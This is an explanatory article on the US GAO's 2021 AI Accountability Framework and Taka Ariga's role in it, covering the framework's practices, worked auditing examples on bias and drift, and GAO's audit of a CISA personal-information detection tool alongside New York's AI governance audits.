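# Taka Ariga and the GAO AI Accountability Framework

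## Who is Taka Ariga, and how did GAO come to write an AI framework?

Taka Ariga became the first chief data scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, in 2019. He stayed until 2024, when he moved to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. At GAO he led the work on the AI Accountability Framework, a guide to what federal agencies should document about their AI systems and how auditors should check them. GAO released it on 30 June 2021. The full report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), contains 31 key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring.

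### GAO and its two rulebooks

The Comptroller General heads GAO, which dates from 1921. Its staff evaluate federal programmes, examine how agencies spend public money and make recommendations. Financial audits test an organisation's accounts, while performance audits assess whether a programme produced the intended results, whether another approach would have worked better, and how far the agency has met the aims Congress set in law. A performance audit can cover an AI system that helps to run a programme. Auditors can ask whether the system meets its goals and whether the agency has a way to notice when it does not.

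The auditors must follow the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book. GAO's *Requirements* says they need evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable, and enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Evidence can be testimony, documents or direct physical inspection. When officials of the audited agency supply information, auditors should find out what those officials did to check that it was sound. Auditors therefore need more than a programme manager's word that a model works.

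Federal agencies must follow the Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government, or Green Book. GAO's *An Introduction to Internal Control* defines internal control as the rules, processes and procedures that an organisation uses to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. The Green Book sets out five components of internal control, including risk assessment and monitoring, and 17 supporting principles, with documentation requirements for each. GAO's *The Green Book* explains that the law requires agency executives to review their controls periodically and report on them every year. The framework is based on the editions of both books in force in 2021, which GAO has since revised.

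### Why a trained model is hard to audit

In older software, programmers wrote the rules, and an auditor could in principle read them and compare them with the law. In machine learning, developers give an algorithm a large set of examples, the training set, and the algorithm adjusts itself until its predictions fit those examples well. Given enough labelled pictures of cats and dogs, it can sort new, unlabelled pictures without anyone having written rules for telling the animals apart. The developers then test the predictions, usually over several rounds, to see whether the system does what they wanted.

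A case GAO took from a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. US health care providers used a model to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care. The developers had left race out of the data but used each patient's health care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tend to spend less than White patients at the same level of need, so the model gave them lower risk scores and the providers overlooked many of them. An auditor who read the list of inputs would have found no mention of race and might well have passed the system. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

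GAO said such a system can be a "black box" either because the software is very hard for anyone to understand, including its makers, or because a vendor keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons. An auditor can address the secrecy with a well-drafted contract, but a model that is hard to understand is a harder problem because it remains so even after the vendor has handed everything over.

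### Ariga's route to GAO

Ariga earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Johns Hopkins University. On the Pondering AI podcast episode *Orchestrating Public Sector AI with Taka Ariga*, he recalled leaving university unsure what to do and joining a consulting firm that delivered financial management analytics for the Pentagon. His official GAO biography lists executive positions at Booz Allen Hamilton, Ernst & Young and Deloitte, where he worked with audit, compliance and legal departments, so he had auditors as clients before he joined GAO. In the same podcast episode, he called auditors "professional skeptics" who dislike anything "automagical" even when the answer is correct.

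Ariga joined GAO in October 2019. According to Nextgov's *GAO Hires First Data Scientist* (2019), he reported to Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, and also became director of a new Innovation Lab. The lab was part of the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which GAO had set up that January. It was meant to try out data science on GAO's audits, for example by searching several large data sets at once for improper payments. Persons told Nextgov that "Taka's not going to lead the audit".

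GAO's *Our Innovation Lab* (2019), the blog post on Ariga's appointment, describes AI as a tool for auditors and doesn't mention auditing other agencies' AI. Four months later, work on the framework had begun. GAO could build on an expert forum on AI from July 2017 and its first technology assessment of AI, which Stephen Sanford, later head of its strategic planning office, had helped to lead.

### Plenty of principles, few procedures

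There were already plenty of official principles for AI by 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had adopted five in May 2019, and 46 countries had signed up to them by the time GAO's framework appeared. The Defense Department adopted five of its own in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Executive Order 13960 added nine for federal agencies in December 2020, ten months into GAO's project, including that AI should be lawful, understandable and regularly monitored.

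An auditor can do little with wording this vague. For example, the Defense Department's definition of "traceable" requires technical experts to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", but doesn't specify which experts, how much understanding they need, or what document would prove it. GAO complained that there was "limited information" on how to put the principles into practice in a way that outsiders could audit. The agencies' own records made auditing even harder. In June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was still recommending that the department adopt a standard definition of AI and keep a central repository of its AI projects, which suggests that an auditor there could not count on a full list of systems to examine.

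In AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, Ariga said the report was "really the first of its kind" to turn such aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, a notice in a magazine for national audit offices, made much the same claim. The claim is generous, since the report's own bibliography lists an AI auditing framework that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2017 and *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK issued in October 2020. GAO also acknowledged that a recent framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went into more detail on technical questions and procedures. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only guidance written for auditors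 across the US government.

### How the team built the framework

The work ran from February 2020 to June 2021. GAO's researchers searched journal articles, government reports and trade publications published between January 2013 and the summer of 2020, and chose 58 for close reading. Experts recommended ten more, bringing the total to 68. The team also held 34 interviews with officials from 15 federal agencies, departments and inspectors general's offices, one state body and one international body, and with people from universities, companies and nonprofits.

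The Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, convened the forum on 9 and 10 September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations. They included Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics; Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic auditing; Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union; and auditors from the offices of federal inspectors general and the New York State Comptroller. The participants received a reading package in advance. The agenda lists Ariga for the opening session, on governance.

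The team compiled a list of practices from this material and sorted their sources into testimony (the forum discussions) and documents. The team counted a practice as "key" only when two or more independent sources had called it important for putting AI into use. The team also checked each practice for relevance to the Yellow Book and the Green Book, asked whether it applied broadly or only in special circumstances, and used professional judgement. The questions that accompany each practice came from the forum, the interviews and the documents. The team based the audit procedures on the types of evidence in the Yellow Book.

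Two sources out of so many is a low bar, and meeting it shows agreement that a practice matters, not that agencies which follow it end up with better AI. The sources also may not always have been "independent". Raji, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College all spoke at the forum and co-wrote works in the bibliography. GAO did not explain how it avoided counting a person's remark and the same person's paper as two sources. This probably matters little for practices as uncontroversial as setting clear goals, but it could matter more for contested ones, such as how to test for bias.

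### What the experts told GAO

Participants named three obstacles to auditing AI in government: scarce expertise, models that nobody can fully explain, and lack of access to systems that agencies buy from vendors.

One cybersecurity auditor said that colleagues understood security and compliance but needed data scientists to interpret the algorithms. Forum participants proposed training staff in-house and borrowing experts, for example through an existing scheme for temporary exchanges between federal agencies and universities. Programme managers needed training too, because an official who does not understand a system cannot explain it to an auditor or to the citizens it affects.

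Opacity had no such remedy. Participants said that most AI systems are hard to analyse directly, even when the auditor has full access to the software, the data and the trained networks. Reading the code is slow and takes skills that auditors may lack, and one participant said such an audit could take up to five years. This largely explains the character of the framework, because auditors who can seldom see why a model gave an answer have to rely on other evidence, such as test results, records of who changed what and why, and minutes showing that the oversight committee met. Participants also pointed to appeals by people whom a system had judged, but one said that their organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another reported a seven-year backlog.

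Participants said that vendors worry about reverse engineering and their intellectual property. Privacy can also block access, because a medical model's training data contains patients' records. Participants proposed writing access into the contract before buying. Canada's government already kept the right to examine and test proprietary components of its automated decision systems when an audit or a court case required it.

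On bias, one participant said that some organisations avoid collecting data on race, sex or age because they fear liability under anti-discrimination law and think it safer not to know. Without those data, neither the organisation nor its auditor can tell whether the model works worse for some groups.

### How independent was the validation?

According to the report's summary, GAO obtained "independent validation of key practices from program officials and subject matter experts". The appendix on method says that GAO sent the draft framework and an outline of the forum's findings to all the forum participants. They returned technical comments and edits, which GAO incorporated "as appropriate". GAO's own specialists also reviewed the draft.

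The outside reviewers were the same people whose remarks had supplied many of the practices, so "expert review by contributors" would have been a more accurate label. Their review was still useful for checking whether GAO had understood them and for catching technical mistakes, since they were independent of GAO and some of them, like the civil liberties lobby and the vendors, had opposing interests. But they were badly placed to notice what the whole group had missed, although GAO cited this step as its safeguard against omitting key practices. The appendix describes no trial of the framework on a working AI system before publication.

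### Who wrote it?

Ariga, Persons and Sanford signed the foreword, and the summary page lists only Ariga as the contact. Later accounts of the authorship differ. EqualAI's podcast *In AI We Trust?* introduced Ariga and Sanford as "the authors". CDO Magazine's *Taka Ariga Named CDO at US Office of Personnel Management* (2024) called Ariga "the lead author", and a later speaker biography, INSA's *Taka Ariga*, uses the same phrase.

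GAO named no author. Its acknowledgements credit eleven staff with key contributions, starting with Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, the assistant director, and the two analysts who ran the project day to day, Sean Manzano until 10 November 2020 and Dennis Mayo from then on. Another 17 people contributed. Mayo wrote to NIST in August 2021 to make sure its staff knew of the report while they drafted their own guidance on AI risk, and he called it "our framework" in *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021). Calling Ariga the "lead author" is fair if it means the senior official who directed the project, but misleading if it suggests that he drafted most of the text, for which there is no evidence either way. His own wording fits the record better. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New OPM CDO Taka Ariga Shares Approach to Human Capital, AI*, he described it as GAO's framework "that I led".

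## What does the framework ask agencies and auditors to do?

GAO divided the key practices under each of the framework's four principles into two groups.

| Principle | Key practices | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | The organisation (6) | The AI system (3) |
| Data | 8 | Data for developing models (5) | Data for running the system (3) |
| Performance | 9 | Components (4) | The whole system (5) |
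| Monitoring | 5 | Continuous monitoring (3) | Keeping or expanding the system (2) |

Each practice is a single sentence, followed by questions agencies can ask themselves before an audit and by audit procedures. The procedures nearly always have three steps: collect certain documents, review them for certain faults and interview certain people. For practice 1.2, on roles and responsibilities, the auditor collects organisation charts and board charters, checks that they make clear who may decide what, and then asks managers whether they understand it the same way, because people may not follow the arrangement described in the documents.

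Auditors run their own tests in only a few of the procedures. GAO tells them to calculate statistics on samples of the training data (practice 2.2) and to run test cases through the models (practice 3.3). Most of the work concerns records the agency already holds, so an agency that tested its model thoroughly but wrote nothing down would do badly.

The list has not changed since 2021. Harris (2025), a GAO director, presented in *Veterans Affairs* the same principles and counts to a House subcommittee when the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was adopting generative AI. Harris said that VA "can use" the framework, not that it must, since agencies have no duty to follow it. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) also lists the framework among the key policies for GAO's own use of AI.

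### Governance

Practice 1.1 calls for clear goals. The auditor reads the agency's plans and checks whether each goal is measurable and states what the agency wants to achieve, who will do it, how and by when. "Improve customer service" would fail, but "halve the time it takes to decide a claim by next October" would probably pass if it came with a named office in charge and a plan for getting there.

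In the harder second half of the same procedure, GAO wants the auditor to determine whether the AI system does the job more effectively, efficiently, economically, ethically and equitably than the agency's conventional methods. This comparison requires a baseline, so an agency that never measured how well its clerks decided claims, for example, cannot show that a model decides them better.

The auditor also assesses whether the structure of roles allows "timely corrections". In practice, somebody needs the authority to change the system when it goes wrong, and the staff who notice the fault need to know who that is.

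Practice 1.6 calls for a risk management plan specific to AI. GAO wants agencies to separate the risks the AI adds from those the business already faces. A bank, for example, faces financial crime with or without a model, and if it lumps the two kinds of risk together, it cannot tell whether the model has made things worse. The auditor therefore asks which risks existed before the system did. The auditor also asks whether the agency has defined its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. Much else in the framework depends on the answer, because GAO sets no tolerances of its own.

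The same practice covers vendors. GAO says that when an agency buys AI, the contract should provide enough access to data, models and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to allow oversight and auditing. Ariga told FedScoop it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property as a shield. But this advice appears in the explanatory text, and none of the 31 sets of audit procedures lists the contract among the documents to collect. An auditor who notices this gap can easily fill it, but one who follows only the procedures could interview the vendor and review the risk plan without reading the clause that determines what the agency may see.

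### Data

The data practices start with provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and how it got to where it is now. Forum participants suggested that auditors ask who collected the data, in what context, how the data were verified, and how they had been altered since. They also wanted records of labelling. If labellers disagree about some images, developers may discard those images, and the model then never learns from the difficult cases.

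Practice 2.2 concerns reliability, which GAO says requires data to be complete, accurate, and a valid measure of what they are meant to measure. In the health care model that underrated Black patients' needs, the spending figures could have been complete and accurate, but spending was not a valid measure of need. Auditors should also check whether the data represent the people the system serves, since a model tends to do well on the kinds of people who are common in its training data and poorly on those who are rare.

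Developers normally train a model on one set of records and test it on another. If some records appear in both, the model can score well because it has in effect memorised the answers, and then do worse on new cases. Practice 2.3 covers this separation, and GAO includes a direct question about how the agency divided its data. The matching audit procedures are weaker. Under them, the auditor collects data schemas (descriptions of how the data are organised), looks for sensitive fields and checks that the data are complete, accurate and valid, but there is no explicit step for finding records that appear in both sets. A competent data scientist would add that step in an afternoon, but an auditor without that background might not know it is needed.

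The framework covers bias in both the data (practice 2.7) and the results (practice 3.8). Data can be biased because they include few people from some group, or because they accurately record past unfairness. More data would help only with the first problem. One forum participant said the agency should define bias with the system's likely effects in mind and assess its data against that definition, so the auditor first needs to find out whether the agency has a definition.

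All of this suits a model that an agency trains on its own files. It suits generative AI less well because, as Harris noted, developers often train it on text and images from the internet. An agency that licenses such a model can document the records it enters, but it may have no provenance records for the training data. A contractual right of access to provenance records helps little if the vendor never kept any.

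### Performance

GAO asks agencies to test the components of a system separately and then the system as a whole. In a hypothetical claims system, one model reads 95% of scanned forms correctly, and a second model decides 95% of claims correctly when the form has been read correctly. Each model might meet its own target, but both steps are correct for only about 90% of claims (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). Testing the whole system shows how many errors reach the public, and the component tests show where those errors arise.

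At both the component and system levels, the agency should define metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", and the auditor asks why it chose them and who was responsible. GAO wants the component metrics to cover bias and equity as well as accuracy, safety and security. It suggests testing the whole system on data unlike any it has processed before and deliberately trying to make it malfunction. Forum participants mentioned fuzz testing, in which testers feed in masses of random data to see whether the system crashes. One participant doubted that current tests could support strong claims of robustness. Where tests can't support such claims, GAO advises agencies to rely less on the AI, supervise it closely or rebuild it so that people can test it properly.

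Practice 3.8 asks the agency to look for bias in the results, for example by measuring accuracy separately for each demographic group. A single accuracy figure hides differences between groups. Tests by NIST, the federal standards laboratory, had found that facial recognition generally worked better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women, and better on younger adults than on children or the elderly.

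Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims. It makes mistakes on 450 of the 9,000 claims from group A (5%) and 200 of the 1,000 from group B (20%). With 650 mistakes in total, the agency can truthfully report that its model is 93.5% accurate, even though members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to get a wrong decision.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to improvement. If the developers cut group A's error rate from 5% to 4%, overall accuracy rises to 94.4%, but the gap between the groups widens from 15 percentage points to 16. If they halve group B's error rate instead, overall accuracy rises to 94.5% and the gap shrinks to 5 points. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the two changes.

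An auditor following practice 3.8 would find the gap if the agency had recorded who belonged to which group. For agencies without such records, one forum participant suggested Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses surnames and places of residence to estimate the probability that each person belongs to a given racial or ethnic group. The sample may also be too small. A representative test set of 200 claims would include only about 20 people from group B and, on average, four errors among them, too few to measure the group's error rate precisely.

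The last performance practice, 3.9, concerns human supervision. GAO borrows three arrangements from Singapore's government. With a human "in the loop", the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor considers a suggested treatment for sepsis. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone. GAO's example is Mayhem, the program that won a Pentagon hacking contest in 2016 by finding and patching software flaws. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can take over. GAO's example is a driver using satellite navigation, which is an odd choice because the driver controls the car the whole time.

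GAO leaves the choice among the three to the agency but says that more supervision may be necessary where a wrong output could affect someone's civil rights or liberties. The auditor collects the supervision procedures and, more usefully, assessments of how the work is divided between people and machine. GAO said in a blog post, *Our New Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that the framework could help to ensure "that humans run the system". Workload figures are a good test of that, because a clerk who has to approve several hundred recommendations a day is formally in the loop but has little time to disagree with any of them.

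### Monitoring, and one practice from start to finish

A system that passed every test at launch can still get worse. Practice 4.1 calls for a plan to monitor the system as often as its use requires. GAO says a model that recognises objects in pictures can go longer between checks than one that detects phishing emails, because the objects seldom change their appearance, while phishers change tactics to avoid detection.

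Under Practice 4.2, an agency should "establish the range of data and model drift that is acceptable". Data drift means that the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for instance because a recession brings in younger claimants. GAO defines model drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. This definition is loose, because a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same input. The usual concern is that the right answer has changed while the model still applies the old pattern, for instance after Congress alters who qualifies for a benefit.

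The auditor first asks whether the agency has set an acceptable range for each kind of drift, whether the range is based on a risk assessment and suits this use, and what mechanisms the agency has for detecting drift. To answer these questions, the auditor collects the monitoring plan and any document that gives the range and explains how the agency chose it, reviews these along with the statistical tests, and then interviews the developers, engineers, data scientists and programme managers.

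Suppose the agency with the invented claims model plans to check the model's overall error rate every month and retrain the model if the rate, which was 6.5% at launch, rises above 8.5%. The plan includes the range, detection method and response that practice 4.2 requires. The auditor must still decide whether the range is "appropriate for mitigating risks", and GAO offers no formula for that.

An auditor can start by asking where the two points came from. If they were the default setting in a vendor's software, the agency has no risk assessment behind its range, and the auditor can report that without any knowledge of statistics. If the agency chose two points for a reason, the auditor has to judge the reasoning. Here the reasoning has a flaw, because group B's error rate could climb from 20% to 35% while group A's stayed at 5%, and the overall rate would reach only 8%, which is inside the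 acceptable range. The agency would do nothing while more than a third of group B received wrong decisions. An auditor who had already worked through practice 3.8 would probably think to check this, which is a reason to read the practices together.

An agency may learn that a decision was wrong only when an appeal succeeds, months or years later, so a monthly error rate can reflect old cases. The agency can see changes in the inputs, such as a different mix of claimants, right away because it doesn't need to know which decisions were correct. A sensible plan would track both the error rate and the inputs.

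Under Practice 4.3, the agency then records its monitoring results, the corrections it made and their effects. The auditor compares the change log with the results over time. If the log lacks dates and versions, nobody can later establish which model decided a particular person's claim.

The two remaining practices concern the system's future. Under practice 4.4 the agency should regularly ask whether it still needs the system, and should have metrics for deciding when to retire it. One forum participant said that a model trained on traffic in 2019 might be useless in 2020, when the pandemic had cut traffic. Under practice 4.5 the agency should identify the conditions for expanding a system. Developers often build a medical model around the patients of one health care system, and GAO warns that it may be biased when hospitals with different patients adopt it.

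### What GAO left out

GAO acknowledges that the framework does not "specify the exact criteria for evaluation or level of acceptable performance", explaining that many of these depend on the use or the field. This is fair, because an error rate that is tolerable in a program that sorts mail could be unacceptable in one that stops people's benefits, and any single figure would be wrong for most systems.

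The framework supplies no numerical criterion for the gap in error rates, so the auditor still has to find a standard elsewhere. Under the Yellow Book, a finding has up to four elements: criteria (what should be the case), condition (what is the case), cause and effect. GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* sets these out for financial audits, and an older Yellow Book chapter, *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, likewise has auditors assess their evidence against criteria. In the invented claims case, the condition is an error rate of 5% for group A and 20% for group B. The effect is that group B suffers 150 more wrong decisions than it would at group A's rate. Finding the cause requires examining the data.

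Forum participants named three places to look for criteria: the agency's own controls and objectives, laws and regulations, and outside standards such as those NIST publishes on cybersecurity. The agency's own objectives may be too narrow. If its only target is 93% overall accuracy, for example, the claims model passes. Anti-discrimination law may apply, but the auditor will need a lawyer to explain how. Participants said that existing outside standards might lack detail on social and ethical questions, and that the right measure of fairness could differ between programmes.

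The auditor can always check whether the agency measured error rates by group, decided whether the difference was tolerable, and wrote down why. GAO's questions support a finding against an agency that did none of this. They are less useful against an agency that carefully measured the difference, recorded it and accepted it. The auditor can ask for the justification and call it weak, but that is the auditor's own judgement, and the agency can dispute it.

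The framework also lacks specific criteria for cybersecurity and privacy. Practice 2.8 has the auditor collect security plans and privacy assessments and check that the agency promptly fixed the faults they revealed, but it does not define adequate protection. For security, auditors can turn to GAO's separate manual for auditing information system controls, whose June 2026 edition is 493 pages long, according to Legis1. They have less guidance on privacy. Federal law requires agencies to assess the privacy impact of systems that hold personal information. An auditor would naturally also look to the government-wide AI guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that GAO found gaps on privacy in that guidance.

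Finally, GAO says that not every practice applies to every system. Practice 2.5, on synthetic and other artificially completed data, is irrelevant to an agency that uses none. Auditors also leave out other practices by choice. When GAO audited a cybersecurity system at the Department of Homeland Security, it selected 11 of the 31 practices. The framework has no rule for selecting practices, so two audit teams could choose different ones and reach different verdicts on the same system.

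## What did Ariga say AI audits should check, and what have audits found?

Shortly before GAO released the framework in June 2021, Ariga told a technology conference that he was happy to trust the agencies developing AI, but that "GAO fundamentally is in the business of verification". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the talk. He later said in interviews and before the Senate what he thought this verification should cover. GAO then tried the framework on a working system at the Department of Homeland Security, and auditors in New York examined how the city and the state govern their AI.

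### Ariga's case in 2021

Ariga told AFCEA that an instruction such as "Thou shalt do no harm" doesn't help programme managers or data scientists with their daily work. He wanted to "empirically verify" how well AI performs and how it affects society, and he thought an auditor's perspective was probably the most effective way to do it.

He also said his team avoided defining AI and didn't prescribe any particular ethics. Instead, the auditor asks which values the organisation has adopted and whether its processes are consistent with them.

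Ariga warned agencies not to deploy a model and forget it, because data and models drift. He described governance as where an agency specifies what it will do, and monitoring as where it verifies that it did it. Khakoo-Mausel, the project's assistant director, called documentation the key audit method for AI, since people can re-create the results of a traditional static model but not those of an AI system. Relying on documentation is in tension with Ariga's hope of verifying performance empirically, because an auditor can read what an agency tested and decided without seeing the system work.

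Vanian (2021), in *Federal watchdog says A.I. vendors need more scrutiny*, interviewed Ariga for Fortune two weeks after the framework's release. "People can't hide behind their IP" (intellectual property), Ariga said. GAO would require government vendors to disclose their training data and reveal more about how their software makes decisions. He said companies like Clearview AI, which had built a huge database of faces from pictures on the internet, "absolutely should" expect tougher reviews. Ariga had met several vendors and seen "a lot of nodding heads", but said GAO didn't know how the industry would react.

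A recent GAO report on facial recognition, which relied on what agencies reported about themselves, showed why Ariga wanted more than their word. The US Probation Office said it had not used Clearview's software during a certain period, but internal Clearview data that BuzzFeed News had seen contradicted this.

Nodding does not commit a vendor to anything, however. Vanian reported that GAO hoped Congress would put pressure on companies that fell short, which suggests that GAO did not expect to make them comply on its own. The way agencies buy AI may also hinder Ariga's plan. GAO (2026) distinguished agency-directed purchases, in which agencies award new contracts for AI, from vendor-driven ones, in which the industry takes the initiative. An agency can insist on audit rights when it writes a new contract, but it may have no obvious opportunity to ask for them when AI is added to software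 it already uses.

### The Senate testimony of May 2023

Ariga testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 16 May 2023. GAO's prepared statement summarises two of the agency's reports, and Khakoo-Mausel and other staff contributed to it, so it is better evidence of GAO's position than of Ariga's own views. The statement is much milder about vendors than Ariga had been in Fortune, noting only that commercial procurement can limit access to key information.

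Most of the statement is about staffing. GAO said the government faced "a severe shortage of digital expertise", including in AI, and drew on a discussion it held in October 2021 with federal technology officials, academics and nonprofits. One participant's agency had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring digital skills. Others said federal agencies could not match private firms' pay and that many candidates would not wait through the slow hiring process. The participants discussed a digital academy, similar to the military academies, to train future civil servants. They thought master's degrees might suit it better than undergraduate ones, because agencies needed people who could already lead projects.

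Other evidence also points to a shortage, which matters because the figure of 2,000 vacancies comes from a single agency and officials who run technology departments have an interest in describing one. Lynne Parker, the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, appeared at the same hearing. Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023) reported that her old post had been empty since she left in August 2022. In March 2026 GAO was still calling on the Internal Revenue Service to address gaps in its AI skills.

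Ariga made the same point in remarks reported by MeriTalk's *Experts*, saying that the government faced barriers in "hiring, managing, and retaining" technical staff. The wording closely follows the prepared statement. His distinctive public contribution was to demand access to vendors' systems. GAO had long made the staffing argument, and had listed gaps in federal scientific and technical skills as a high-risk area since 2001.

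### The Homeland Security audit

GAO published its audit of the department on 7 February 2024, after 17 months of work. Two directors, Candice Wright and Kevin Walsh, signed it. Ariga and Khakoo-Mausel were among the principal contributors.

The auditors began with the department's 2022 inventory of AI use cases. The department's technology office had received 79 entries from across the department, removed some, including those that were too sensitive or purely research, and published 21. Two of the 21 were cybersecurity tools, both part of a service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of the department, uses to share information about cyber threats with companies and other governments. One tool scored how much confidence users could place in a submission. The other, Automated PII Detection, looked for personally identifiable information such as names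 and email addresses.

GAO meant to examine both. In July 2023, ten months into the audit, CISA staff said that the scoring tool was not AI. They didn't know how to remove it from the inventory, and it was still listed in November. The technology office replied that the tool met the broad definition of AI in the executive order that required the inventory. GAO accepted CISA's view and concluded that the inventory was inaccurate.

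GAO was right that nobody had checked whether the entries were AI, as the technology office admitted. It is less clear whether the scoring tool is AI. GAO calls it "a predictive model" but offers no technical analysis. It notes that the framework uses a broader idea of AI than the legal definitions do, so the tool might have qualified as AI under GAO's own approach. An auditor checking a list of AI systems needs a definition of AI, even though Ariga's team could do without one in a guide to good practice.

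That left Automated PII Detection, which CISA first developed in 2015. It searches threat reports for personal information so that analysts can delete any that is unrelated to the threat. At first, staff reviewed every submission that might contain personal information, but the volume became too great and CISA changed the rules. The version it deployed in 2018 sends analysts only submissions with more than one type of personal information in a single field.

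GAO selected 11 practices that covered all four principles, suited an early stage of AI adoption and were relevant to this tool. For each practice, an analyst compared CISA's evidence with the framework's questions and justified a rating. A second analyst then reviewed the rating.

| Practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clear goals | Mostly implemented | CISA measured accuracy but had no measure for speed, another of its goals |
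| 1.2 Roles and responsibilities | Partially | CISA's general project rules covered only one of the subdivisions involved |
| 1.5 Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted other agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| 1.7 Specifications | Fully | CISA explained how the technical specifications served its goals |
| 1.8 Compliance | Fully | CISA identified the relevant privacy laws and reviewed changes to the service |
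| 2.1 Data sources | Not implemented | CISA had no record of where the development data came from |
| 2.2 Data reliability | Not implemented | Officials knew of no assessment |
| 3.1 Component documentation | Mostly | CISA could not show how it had optimised the tool's settings |
| 3.5 System documentation | Minimally | CISA had no record of how it tested performance before deployment |
| 3.9 Human supervision | Fully | CISA had written procedures for the analysts |
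| 4.1 Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the wider service but not this tool |

The boundaries between ratings are vague. "Fully implemented" means the agency "fully or largely" addressed the key considerations, and "mostly" means it addressed most of them. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about which applies, though the two failures on data are much clearer.

CISA officials thought the development data might have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, but they couldn't be sure. The people who had done the work were no longer available, and the agency's rule was to keep records for three years. CISA had lost the evidence itself; no vendor had withheld it as intellectual property. GAO still recommended that CISA document the sources, and the department agreed. CISA may be able to comply only by assembling new data and using them to test or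 rebuild the tool.

CISA gave the auditors screenshots to show that certain changes had cut processing time, but they could not verify that the screenshots came from work on this tool. Of the five test reports CISA also supplied, three concerned the wider service, one covered the human review function, and only one covered the tool's own performance. CISA ran the tests in that last report after the 2018 version was already in use.

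A senior official in the technology office objected that the department had followed its existing purchasing process, which did not require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This is a reasonable defence of decisions made in 2015, six years before the framework existed, but a weaker one for later decisions. GAO noted that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022, when the department's own AI strategy already called for continual validation. GAO could hold the department to that strategy more firmly than to GAO's voluntary framework, because the department had set the strategy for itself.

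GAO made eight recommendations, one on checking the inventory and seven on the tool, and the department accepted them all. Two years later, in February 2026, GAO's page for the audit still listed all eight as open. GAO changes a recommendation's status only after confirming what the agency did, so the department may have done more than the page shows.

### Does checking documents show that a system works?

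After 17 months, GAO could not tell Congress how often Automated PII Detection misses personal information, partly because it left out the framework's practices on defining performance metrics and measuring the tool against them. From the performance group, it picked two practices on documentation and one on human supervision.

CISA had documented that its rule changes reduced false positives, cases where the tool mistakes harmless data for personal information. Fewer false positives do not show that the tool catches real personal information, since a tool that flagged nothing would have none. CISA also stopped sending analysts submissions with only one type of personal information, which saved them work but may have let more real names and addresses through. GAO rated human supervision as fully implemented because CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate and had written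 procedures for it, but the rating did not assess the submissions that no analyst sees.

The best reply is that a test by the auditors would have shown how the tool performed on one day, while CISA needs to know how it performs all year and after every update. Only the agency can do that much testing, and an outsider can check it only if the agency keeps records. The auditors also read the five test reports, rather than just confirming that they existed. They found that CISA had no record of testing the tool's performance before it went into use, which is a good reason for doubt whether or not the tool works.

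This reply justifies a finding against an agency with poor records, but not confidence in an agency with good ones, which may have tested the wrong thing. Auditors could reduce that risk with a small test of their own. CISA officials said they already used synthetic data to check that the tool kept running, so auditors could write 1,000 fake submissions, each containing some personal information, and count how many the tool missed. If it missed 30, its miss rate would be 3%, and sampling error would put the true rate for submissions of that kind between about 2% and 4%. This test would be better evidence of how well the tool protects the public's privacy than any of the 11 ratings, though it would not cover formats that the auditors had failed to imagine.

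### New York City and New York State

Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office attended GAO's forum in 2020. Their AI audits have examined whole governments instead of single tools. The first covered New York City from January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled four agencies, responsible for child welfare, policing, schools and buildings. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported that the audit concluded the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had to report certain uses of AI every year but had no rules on how to use it.

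The comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's technology office had only partially implemented each of his three recommendations: to adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy and establish effective governance. The office still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for ensuring data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias. People in city government also still disagreed about what counted as AI, as people at Homeland Security had.

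The city had made some progress. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, it had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun developing a risk assessment process. But agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Without a complete inventory, it is unclear whether agencies are reporting more fully or using more tools.

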